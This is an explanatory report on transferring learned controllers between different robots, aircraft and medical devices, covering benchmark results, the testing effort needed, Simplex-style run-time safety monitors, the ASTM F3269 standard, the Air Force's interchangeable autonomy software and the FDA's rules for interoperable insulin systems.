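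7. A simple feedback controller drives each joint towards its target. How closely the joint follows depends on the arm's weight, friction and motors, and whether the cup stays in the hand depends on the gripper. After 15 or 25 commands, the next chunk takes over.

Commands also have a scale. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) converts its network's outputs into distances using the range of movements in the training data, and keeps the same conversion on new robots. If an integrator's software doubled the conversion factor, the arm would move in the right direction but twice as far. This would be like doubling the actuator strength b in the lane-keeping example.

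Two bodies can differ in ways that the format of their data does not show. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two arms, the Piper and the Piper-X, with identical sensor configurations and the same number of joint readings. A network that receives only these inputs has no direct signal of which arm it is moving. Yet turning a joint by 10 degrees moves the hand about 5 cm if the hand is 30 cm from the joint, and about 7 cm if it is 40 cm away.

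Some humanoids have a further layer of control. In *CLIFT* (2026), the VLA sets a walking speed, a heading, and target angles for the arms and hands. A separate learned controller keeps the robot balanced and commands the individual joints. An integrator moving this VLA to another humanoid would have to reassess both controllers.

### Changing one thing at a time in simulation

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many VLAs complete more than 90% of them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on versions of these tasks with one feature changed at a time. They changed features of the body, such as the camera's position or the arm's starting pose, and of the setting, such as the lighting or the wording of the instruction.

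The table shows the success rates of π0, MCF-Proto and ΔWAM. π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, completed 94% of the unchanged tasks. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (May 2026) introduced MCF-Proto, and *ΔWAM* (October 2026) introduced the model of the same name.

| What changes | Body or setting | π0 | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Body | 16% | 70% | 61% |
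| Arm's starting pose | Body | 7% | 66% | 96% |
| Lighting | Setting | 80% | 98% | 87% |
| Background | Setting | 79% | 93% | 94% |
| Wording of the instruction | Setting | 61% | 80% | 91% |
| Layout of objects | Setting | 70% | 82% | 58% |

The two body changes reduced π0's performance by far the most. A year later, ΔWAM performed well from new starting poses but still failed in about four of ten trials with a moved camera, and it did worse than π0 when the objects were rearranged. An integrator therefore can't assume that a newer controller is better under every change.

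*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers an explanation for the effect of changing bodies. If a network gives its commands in a fixed frame of reference, the same action, such as approaching a cup from above, can require very different numbers when the viewpoint or pose changes. MCF-Proto instead bases its frame of reference on the robot's current observations.

*RoboSeed* (2026) found a similar pattern in another recent model, with 66% for camera changes, 61% for starting poses and 95% for lighting, but cautions that the categories differ in difficulty. A small camera shift and a drastic change of lighting would give a different ranking, so the percentages do not show that cameras matter more than lighting in general.

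The camera scores may also overstate how well a controller would handle a real change of body, because the benchmark moves only the external camera, while an integrator with a new arm will often change the wrist camera too. In Fei and colleagues' tests, one model succeeded in 60% of these trials when it had both cameras, but a version using only the external camera succeeded in 17%. For this reason, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) removes the wrist view from its experiments.

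High scores on reworded instructions can be misleading too. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, one model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The model had coped with new wording because the wording had little effect on its movements. Ai and colleagues report progress on this problem. When told to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish bin, the reverse of its training, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models.

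### The same network on a slower computer

The computer is also part of the body, and its speed determines how old the images are when the robot acts on them. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) estimates that π0 needs about 3 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a data-centre processor next to the robot, and about 53 on a processor built for use inside robots. With a distant server and a slow mobile connection, the estimated delay is about 273 milliseconds, or 13 commands at 50 commands a second. That is one command more than the longest delay Physical Intelligence simulated when training π0.7. Measured times can be longer than these estimates, and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 150 milliseconds for π0.5, π0's successor, on its own hardware.

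The effect of a delay depends on the task. In *VLALagBench* (2026), robots handled objects moving at 10 cm per second. A 100-millisecond delay, during which the object moves 1 cm, cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Out-of-date images mainly affected tasks that need precision. Tasks that need continuous motion suffered because the robot paused while the network computed.

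A robot can avoid these pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one. But the robot and the objects have moved by the time the new chunk starts, which can make the motion jerky and unstable, according to *VLASH* (2025). In the simulations of *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025), success with the simplest version of this method fell sharply once the delay reached three commands. Newer methods reduce this drop by correcting the chunk or by allowing for the delay in training. A supplier could therefore state a maximum delay as an assumption of use, as in the lane-keeping contract, but it would have to find a separate limit for each task by experiment.

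### Moving to a different arm

Replacing the whole arm changes many of these features at once. *PointPilot* (2026) tested two controllers in simulation, moving them without retraining from a robot called ALOHA to two others, ARX and Piper, with 100 trials per task. X-VLA's success rate fell by 11 percentage points on ARX and by 65 on Piper, which looks less like ALOHA. The PointPilot controller's success rate fell by 10 points on ARX and 17 on Piper. Its network predicts how the object should move, and conventional software then works out how the particular arm can produce that motion.

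Simulators imperfectly reproduce some effects present in real robots, such as contact forces and the behaviour of individual motors. Zha and colleagues tested VLAs on three real arms that were absent from their own model's training data: a YAM, a Kinova, and a Franka (a common research arm) with a new gripper and wrist camera. They ran two tasks on each arm, with 20 trials per task.

A version of π0.5 tuned for a standard Franka set-up performed about as well on it as Zha and colleagues' model, LAP-3B. On the three new arms, LAP-3B succeeded in more than half of trials on average without retraining, while the tuned π0.5 and the other publicly available vision-language-action models tested completed none.

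The likely reason is that, during training, part of LAP-3B's network had to describe each movement in words, such as "move forward 5 cm", alongside the ordinary numerical commands. The team trained other models with the same design and data but without these descriptions, and the best of them succeeded about half as often as LAP-3B on the new arms.

Another method, *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026), hides the gripper from the network by masking it in every wrist-camera image, where it fills a large and constant part of the view. The paper reports that a VLA trained with one simple gripper then worked without retraining on another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand. The mask comes from a geometric model of the hand, so the integrator has to supply an accurate model.

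### Training on many bodies

Developers have tried to make controllers less dependent on one body by training them on data from many. The Open X-Embodiment dataset of 2023 pooled recordings from a few dozen types of robot, a small sample of possible bodies. Tests of the RT-X models trained on it showed that demonstrations from one robot could improve performance on another. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* model still needed extra training for each new robot. After that training, it completed 63% of its tasks on a two-armed Franka.

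Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) that one set of weights could control an ALOHA robot, a two-armed Franka and the Apollo humanoid. Each robot could also perform some tasks that people had demonstrated only on another. The company's training method for transferring movements between robots helped less on the humanoid, perhaps because its body differs most from the others.

Physical Intelligence had demonstrations of laundry folding on small, light arms but none on its UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. Without further training, its π0.7 network folded shirts on the UR5e arms in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. On the small arms, operators often tilted the gripper to approach the cloth, but π0.7 approached it vertically with the UR5e, which suits that robot better. This is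 evidence that such networks can do more than replay movements from their training.

However, the training data included other tasks on the UR5e, so it was not a new body. Ai and colleagues put success at 60 to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar tasks. They add that the dataset is so large that it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* and the *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* also describe tests of new tasks on robots from the training data. The tests by Zha and colleagues on completely new arms are more relevant to a supplier that doesn't know its buyers' machines, and success there was lower.

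The figures for π0.7 and the Gemini Robotics models come only from the companies that make them. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's newest version as more dexterous, reliable and safe. The company's product page, *Gemini Robotics*, describes the models as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". The experiments with version 1.5 support a much narrower claim, because they covered three robots, all in the training data.

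### Real-world tests on four robots

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, came from universities and several robotics and AI organisations, not the developers of these company models. It tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. In 5,699 paired trials without task-specific training, no model completed more than 13% of tasks in any of six categories. The success rate was 31% on the tasks people rated easiest and 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

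In a separate test, the team retrained each VLA with 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site on the same robot. They then ran 25 trials on each of five tasks per robot. The table gives the success rates of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

| Robot | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | 78% | 82% |
| Franka | 84% | 42% |
| Two-armed YAM | 94% | 20% |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 0% | 0% |

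A comparison of the two models on the SO-101 alone would have favored GR00T, which did far worse on the next two robots. Across all five VLAs, the agreement between the four rankings was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The tasks also differed between robots, so the body alone may not explain the changes.

By the FAA's reasoning about modified software, π0.5 retrained for the YAM and π0.5 retrained for the Franka would be different controllers, each needing its own certification evidence.

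### Controllers that identify their own body

A supplier could avoid retraining by giving the network a description of the body. HoloBrain-0.5, for example, receives a standard file that lists the robot's joints and how they connect. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a simple label such as "robot 7" can only pick out a body from the training data, so the description has to include the new robot's physical properties. This makes the description safety-critical, because a wrong entry could cause the same kind of failure as the wrong weight in the YFQ-42A's autopilot.

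Other controllers estimate the body's properties from its movements. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a controller for four-legged robots that uses a short record of recent motion to infer the robot's load, the range of each joint and whether a joint has locked. The controller then adjusts how the robot walks. In *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026), the robot makes test movements to help a network estimate properties such as the robot's total mass.

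These methods also suit bodies that change in use, for example when a robot picks up a heavy box. But the robot has to move before the estimate is good, so an assessor would want to know what it might do in those first moments. The assessor would also need evidence about how large the errors can be and what happens with a body outside the range used in training.

### How failure looks

The signs of an unsuitable body are usually in the robot's movements, not in an error message.

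A controller can move without hesitation and still be wrong. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they moved objects, the arm went to the old position. Success fell to zero when objects were moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units for two older models, and more than about 0.4 for π0.5. These tests changed the setting rather than the body, but moving the camera could produce the same error, because the object would then appear in an unexpected part of the image.

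Drift can build up within a chunk of commands, while the robot is acting on an old image. If each command is a small relative movement and the arm falls 1 mm short every time, the hand is 2.5 cm off after 25 commands. The network can try to correct this when it receives the next image, so drift matters most when chunks are long. The humanoid in *CLIFT* carries out 1.6 seconds of commands before the VLA plans again.

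Jerks and oscillation are often signs of a timing problem. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes jumps where one chunk of actions replaces another, and these get worse when the robot keeps moving during the computation. Late corrections can also make the hand overshoot back and forth, as the van did in the lane-keeping example.

Controllers with low success rates can fail in very different ways. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of closing a laptop, a vision-language-action model (VLA) called G0.5 touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 trials, but failed to get it halfway in 24. MolmoAct2 got the lid almost closed in 24 trials but finished in only 7. An engineer might fix MolmoAct2 by adjusting the final push, whereas G0.5 seems to lack most of the movement.

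A controller can also perform well on one task and behave dangerously on another, even in the same body. On the two-armed YAM robot, LingBot-VLA v2 completed 96% of the trials with a microwave door, but evaluators stopped its drawer test for safety after one trial.

### How many trials a new body needs

Studies on real robots typically run 10 to 25 trials per task, which is plenty to detect a collapse like the one Zha and colleagues found. If a controller's true success rate were 50%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about one in a million. But 10 to 25 trials are too few to establish high reliability. Even 25 successes in 25 trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

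Suppose an integrator wants to know whether a controller works less well in its robot than in the supplier's. A standard approximation for the number of trials needed on each robot is

n ≈ 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates on the two robots. This number gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The table assumes 90% success on the supplier's robot and 3.5 minutes per trial, the average in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), where 480 trials took 28 hours of robot time.

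| True success rate on the new robot | Trials on each robot | Robot time for one task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 1 hour |
| 70% | 59 | 3.4 hours |
| 80% | 196 | 11 hours |
| 85% | about 680 | 40 hours |

The supplier can run its half of the tests once and give the results to every buyer, but each integrator has to run the other half. A successful move to one new arm is weak evidence about the next. X-VLA lost 11 points on one arm and 65 on another. Results for one task also can't replace results for another. After retraining on the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder.

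This kind of testing can't practically show that a failure rate is very low. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. At 3.5 minutes per trial, one robot would have to run continuously for 73 days to test a single task. An integrator can shorten the work by first testing what has changed, such as the camera position or the delay, and by using simulation to choose the hardest cases. Google DeepMind ran more than 90% of its development tests for Gemini Robotics 1.5 in simulation, which ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots. But even a correct ranking doesn't give any one model's failure rate, and the company still considers real tests necessary.

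### Task success is not safety

Almost all of these figures measure how often a robot finishes its task. In LIBERO, a trial counts as a success if the goal is met at any moment before time runs out. An arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the basket can still succeed, unless the goal includes a condition about the glass.

A success rate also doesn't show how a controller fails. Suppose one controller finishes 95% of its tasks but swings the arm at full speed in the other 5%, while another finishes 70% and stops whenever it fails. The first would score higher, but the second could be much safer beside people. To compare their safety, an integrator would need records of speed, contact force and distance from people in every trial, including the successful ones.

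Nguyen and colleagues allow evaluators to stop a trial that might damage the robot or nearby objects. Evaluators did so in two tests on the YAM, LingBot-VLA v2's with the drawer and GR00T's with the microwave, which ended after nine trials. Both models received zero for the whole task, as would a robot that stood still for all 25 trials.

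## Safety limits enforced by the host machine

In these tests, a person stopped the robot when a trial looked dangerous. A machine in everyday use may have nobody nearby to stop it, so its manufacturer can build a host monitor into the machine. This separately assured function checks the controller's commands and overrides any that would put the machine in a state from which it could not safely recover. Control engineers call this method run-time assurance because the protection acts while the machine is running.

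*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller was a person, and Auto GCAS didn't need to detect that he was unconscious, because it only predicted the path of an emergency pull-up and compared it with the terrain.

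### A controller, a monitor and a backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It has a capable primary controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler backup controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two drives the machine. At each step:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach by carrying out that command.
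3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If it could, the host carries out the command. If not, the backup takes over.

If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, it stays safe whatever the primary controller proposes. Every command that passes the check leads to another such state, and when a command fails the check, the backup can still keep the machine safe. This proof needs no facts about the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller, and that it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex.

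The backup can be far less capable than the controller it replaces. A ground robot's backup can simply stop, and a drone's can hover. An ordinary aeroplane can do neither, so its backup might fly in a safe circle. Zheng and colleagues describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller supplies the skill but its power to move the machine depends on the monitor.

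In the traditional design, engineers also verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this step. The backup computes a complete path to safety, and the monitor checks it. If a later path fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup, because the proof depends on the monitor and its model of the machine.

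Simplex began as a way to replace controllers in a machine that engineers already knew. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper on safely upgrading control software while it runs. The bus maker can prove its monitor and backup once and then try modules from several suppliers, which meets half the need of a market in AI controllers. But the suppliers cannot reuse that proof for the van, because it applies only to the bus.

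### Whether a robot can still stop

Take a warehouse robot driving towards a person, with braking as its backup. The distance it needs to stop is

v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes act, and a is how hard it brakes. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.4 m before the brakes act and 1 m afterwards, or 1.4 m in all. If a heavier load halves the braking to 1 m/s², the total rises to 2.4 m.

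Suppose engineers set the monitor for the empty robot, so that it triggers the brakes 1.4 m from a person. The loaded robot travels 0.4 m before the brakes act, has 1 m left, and hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. The monitor and the backup both worked as designed, but with the wrong value of a. A monitor that is given the robot's weight could limit the loaded robot to about 1.5 m/s, so that it can stop within 1.4 m.

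The monitor also has to account for the time between checks. If it checks ten times a second, the robot travels 0.2 m between checks, so the empty robot has to start braking when the person is 1.6 m away. At 1.5 m, another interval at full speed would leave only 1.3 m.

Switching suddenly to full braking is harsh, so some monitors adjust the command gradually, choosing the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed. For the robot, leave out the reaction time and let s be the distance to spare after a full stop:

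s = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the person. The monitor lets s shrink only at a limited rate, which falls to zero as s does. If that rate is s per second, the greatest acceleration u it allows is

u = −a + a·s/v

This gives the following limits at 2 m/s:

| Distance to the person | Empty robot (a = 2 m/s²) | Loaded robot (a = 1 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | May speed up by 1 m/s² | May hold its speed |
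| 3 m | May hold its speed | Must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 2 m | Must brake at 1 m/s² or more | Must brake fully |
| 1 m | Must brake fully | Can no longer stop in time |

The right response to a given command at a given distance depends on the load, even when the controller is the same. Braking also depends on the tyres and the floor, and the reaction time depends on the computer and the brakes. The monitor therefore belongs to the body, and assessors have to certify the two together. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) also says that engineers have to design the Simplex switching rule for each system.

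Engineers can allow for errors in the monitor's model of the machine by assuming the weakest braking they expect. However, they have to find that figure by testing, and Zheng and colleagues note that a threshold from tests is not a formal guarantee.

### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the method into a standard, F3269, mainly for drones. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) calls the unassured part the "complex function". This could be a neural network, or a car component whose source code the aircraft maker cannot obtain. The manufacturer surrounds it with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions.

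Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, warn that readers can easily mistake F3269 for a way of certifying complex flight controllers. It uses certified parts around an uncertified controller to keep it within bounds. These parts need the same assurance level that the controller would have needed, which is level A or B for the learned landing module. Conventional software can reach those levels, and keeping the monitor and the recovery function simple helps.

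F3269 also requires that at every point where the controller operates, the aircraft has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the manufacturer has to develop it or prohibit operation there.

The landing module shows how demanding this is. At 100 metres, the recovery function could climb away and circle. A few metres above the runway, with the engines at low power, some aircraft might touch down before they could climb. The heights at which this could happen depend on the aircraft's mass and engines, so a manufacturer can't reuse the figures from another type. A conventional automatic landing system could take over at those heights, but then the manufacturer might not need the learned module. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance wherever a simple controller would meet the requirements.

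The standard places its requirements in the specification of the "larger system", such as the aircraft, and does not cover hardware and software integration. In return, the manufacturer is freer to change the controller. ASTM intends the 2021 edition to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But under the FAA's circular on reusable software, even changing a controller gain requires a new acceptance.

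### What remains to be shown about the controller

Monitors and backups can fail too, so the controller's quality still matters. Suppose a controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one such command in 10,000. An accident then happens about once in 10 million hours. If the controller is poorly suited to a new body and issues a dangerous command every hour, the same monitor and backup allow an accident about once in 10,000 hours.

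A monitor still greatly reduces the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that the controller issues dangerous commands less than once in 1,000 hours, an integrator needs about 3,000 hours of trials without a dangerous command. Showing the same overall accident rate without a monitor would take about 30 million hours. The integrator has to establish the monitor's failure rate separately, but can do so using analysis and exhaustive tests that are impractical for a large neural network.

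### Flight software and mission software from different companies

The largest current attempt to separate a controller from its host is the US Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), developed for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. According to the US Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker supplies the flight autonomy, which performs the primary flight functions. Another company supplies the mission autonomy, which handles tactics, and the aircraft maker integrates it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, an Air Force officer called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat".

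The architecture is expected to reduce approval work. The 2025 presentation lists minimal effects on airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly safely, as one of its advantages when the service adds new capabilities. The service published the architecture in July 2026, and Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* makes a stronger claim, that mission software can be updated rapidly "without impacting airworthiness".

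These announcements emphasise separating the two kinds of software, which relies on partitioning, but give little detail about how the flight software checks a command. The architecture provides run-time assurance if the flight software rejects any command that would leave no safe recovery. Flight software that only keeps the aircraft stable while carrying out commands could still fly it into a hillside.

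The first flights took place in February 2026. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A for more than four hours, carrying out commands from an operator on the ground. On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of planned tests. The aircraft then switched in flight to Anduril's own Lattice software, which completed the same tests before the aircraft landed.

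On 15 April, Northrop Grumman switched between three companies' software during a three-hour flight, as McDonald (2026) reports in *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap*. A test pilot first took the aircraft to altitude. This swap was more limited than Anduril's, because Northrop's Prism software stayed in control and loaded a combat-patrol skill from each of the other two companies.

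The programme has also changed the body, which is a harder test than changing the software. The US Air Force's page *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* lists successful flights by both Sidekick and Hivemind on both General Atomics' and Anduril's aircraft. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in flight in early October. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind had flown several of the aircraft together for the first time.

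These flights show that the interfaces work, since software from different companies exchanged data with an aircraft, sent commands that it accepted, and handed over control in flight. The flights show much less about safety in use. The published accounts give no failure rates and don't report whether the flight software ever had to refuse a command. Northrop had made eight mission-autonomy flights by mid-April, far too few to establish a low failure rate. Separating the software also doesn't protect against faults on the flight side, such as the wrong weight in the autopilot that caused the YFQ-42A crash.

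Two aircraft flying in formation can collide even when each stays within its own limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. A monitor for that rule needs the position and speed of both aircraft. If the wingman is closing fast, the monitor has to act well before the distance falls to 30 metres, while there is still room to turn away.

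### Hazards that limits on motion miss

A monitor can enforce only conditions that the host can measure. These include speed, height, force and distance, but many harmful actions stay within the limits on all of them. A medical pump's monitor can block a tenfold overdose, but without the patient's records it will allow a normal dose of a drug the patient is allergic to. A household robot can pour cleaning fluid into a drinking glass without exceeding its speed or force limits. Mission software can choose the wrong target while keeping the aircraft within its flight limits.

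More rules help only when engineers can make them precise. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a requirement to "select a safe landing site", which has no exact meaning until somebody specifies the context, the assumptions and the uncertainty to allow for. If nobody can define a hazard this precisely, the host offers no protection against it, and the safety argument has to rely on the supplier's evidence about the controller.

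### Monitors that share the controller's sensors

The accident rate of one in 10 million hours holds only if the monitor's failures are independent of the controller's. If one dangerous command in 100 comes from a sensor fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting the danger, accidents happen about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

Perception errors have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues describe a case where the software's map of the scene is missing a pedestrian. Every check that uses the map can then be logically correct while the vehicle drives toward that pedestrian. A second copy of the perception network would probably miss the same pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that simple duplication remains vulnerable to design faults the copies share, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the number of shared failures.

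A robot whose controller uses cameras could use a laser scanner as its monitor. The scanner measures distance without recognising objects, which makes it easier to assure. But a scanner mounted at ankle height detects a person's legs but misses the edge of a table, so the integrator has to compare the scanner's field of view with the robot's shape and the places where it will work. If the monitor has to distinguish a child from a cardboard box, it may also need learned perception.

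False data can also make the backup itself dangerous. Without protection, a failed navigation sensor could have made Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers added hardware and software tests to detect such failures, and the system does not start a recovery if equipment it depends on has failed.

### Takeovers that cause harm

The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, ranked three requirements, with doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly, because a pull-up that saves an aircraft in a dive could cause a crash in any of these situations.

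Whether a takeover is acceptable can also depend on the setting. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo-drone project, ALAADy, in which a monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. Ending the flight suits a small aircraft over unpopulated land but could kill people in a city. Similarly, full braking is usually safe for an empty warehouse robot but can injure standing passengers on a bus.

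Two monitors can require incompatible actions. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, when the only good way to avoid the ground is to cross the airspace boundary. In one NASA-developed design, the software deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even though the aircraft may break the other limit. A single integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues report that integration costs much more and takes longer.

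The host also needs a rule for when to return control. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, a controller that still proposes the same command will trigger the monitor again, and control may switch rapidly between the two. The host can instead wait until the machine reaches a particular state or a person approves. A learned controller may then resume from a position that was rare in its training, so the integrator should include takeovers and restarts in trials.

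### The cost in usefulness

Safety margins reduce the performance the buyer paid for. If the warehouse robot cannot weigh its load, its monitor must be set for the heaviest one, so the robot must keep 2.4 m from people at full speed even when empty. In a busy aisle, it might seldom reach that speed. Run-time assurance also adds cost, parts that can fail, and ways for an attacker to interfere.

Users may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Engineers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. For low flying, pilots can also choose a setting with smaller margins,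 which gives less protection.

The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the machine. A fighter pilot cannot accept many false alarms, but the designers of a lift door can, because a door that reopens for no reason is a minor annoyance, while one that closes on a person is dangerous.

The first edition of F3269, in 2017, suggested that repeated takeovers in one mission may mean the complex function is not working properly. An integrator can count takeovers during trials in its own machine. If a driving module triggers the monitor once a week in the van and twenty times a day in the bus, the bus maker has good reason to reject it or ask the supplier to change it, even if every takeover ended safely.

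## What interchangeable controllers would need

A bus maker that rejects one driving module can try another only if modules from several suppliers fit its vehicle. The United States already has such a scheme for automated insulin dosing, in which a patient's glucose sensor, pump and dosing software can come from different companies.

### Three medical devices with separate rules

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little infused insulin lets glucose rise to dangerous levels, while too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may have a seizure or pass out. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose and a controller adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers, typically every five minutes.

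The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to clear insulin pumps as stand-alone devices or approve them as part of a single predefined system, as the FDA explained when it authorised the first interoperable pump. Between March 2018 and December 2019, it created separate device types for sensors, pumps and controllers. Each type has its own "special controls", requirements that every device of that type must meet.

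| Device and regulation | What the maker must prove | What the maker must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor (21 CFR 862.1355) | Accuracy in patients, and no gaps in data long enough to disrupt connected devices | Accuracy at different glucose levels, and how often gaps occur and how long they last |
| Pump (21 CFR 880.5730) | Accurate delivery, detection of blockages, and safe therapy when the controller's commands stop | Typical and worst-case delivery, and the longest delay before a blockage alarm |
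| Controller (21 CFR 862.1356) | Good results in patients, and safe therapy when a connection fails | Compatible sensors, pumps and insulins by name, and harm observed in the clinical study |

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical limits for sensors. More than 85% of a sensor's readings below 70 mg/dL (low glucose) must be within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. The maker has to show this with 95% confidence, so a small study needs a better result than a large one. If 88% of the readings are close enough, a study of 1,000 independent readings passes, but a study of 100 fails. In the clinical study, the sensor must also never read below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70. A controller's designer can therefore allow for the worst sensor the rules permit without knowing its brand.

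The pump rules rely more on disclosure. Under FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), a maker might report how much insulin a typical pump delivered in its first 1, 6 and 12 hours, and the same figures for the pumps that delivered the least and the most. If the controller's commands stop arriving, the pump must keep the patient safe, for example by returning to a preset rate.

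The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) comes closest to a separate certificate for a controller. The maker must write specifications for the sensors and pumps the controller can work with and for the device that will host its software, and must have a strategy for ensuring that those devices meet them. These specifications serve as legally binding assumptions of use. Unless the FDA makes an exception, the controller may take readings only from sensors cleared under the sensor rules and command only pumps cleared under the pump rules.

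Both the controller and the pump must record commands and confirmations. If a patient receives too much insulin, investigators can then tell whether the controller requested too much or the pump delivered more than requested. The controller's maker also needs a written plan that divides complaint handling, investigations and reporting among the companies involved.

### A controller waiting for a pump

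Tidepool, an American non-profit, built its controller, Tidepool Loop, as an iPhone app. It is based on DIY Loop, which people with diabetes had developed for themselves. The FDA clearance letter and summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describe how Tidepool tested the app.

Tidepool kept the code for each sensor and pump in a plug-in, separate from the dosing software. It first ran a generic test plan on simulated devices, which let testers drain the pump's battery, empty its reservoir or trigger errors. Each real device then has its own test plan. Tidepool also ran more than 2,900 automated test cases on each version of the software.

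The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023, 767 days after receiving the application, according to 510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop* (2023). There was still no pump on the market for it to control. The FDA had reviewed Tidepool's procedures for adding a pump and the criteria the pump would have to meet, but Tidepool could not distribute the app until a pump met those criteria.

Two possible partners dropped out. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that Medtronic and Tidepool stopped developing a compatible pump, and that Insulet put all its available resources into its own Omnipod products. Both companies sell their own automated systems, so they had less reason than a new company to support someone else's controller.

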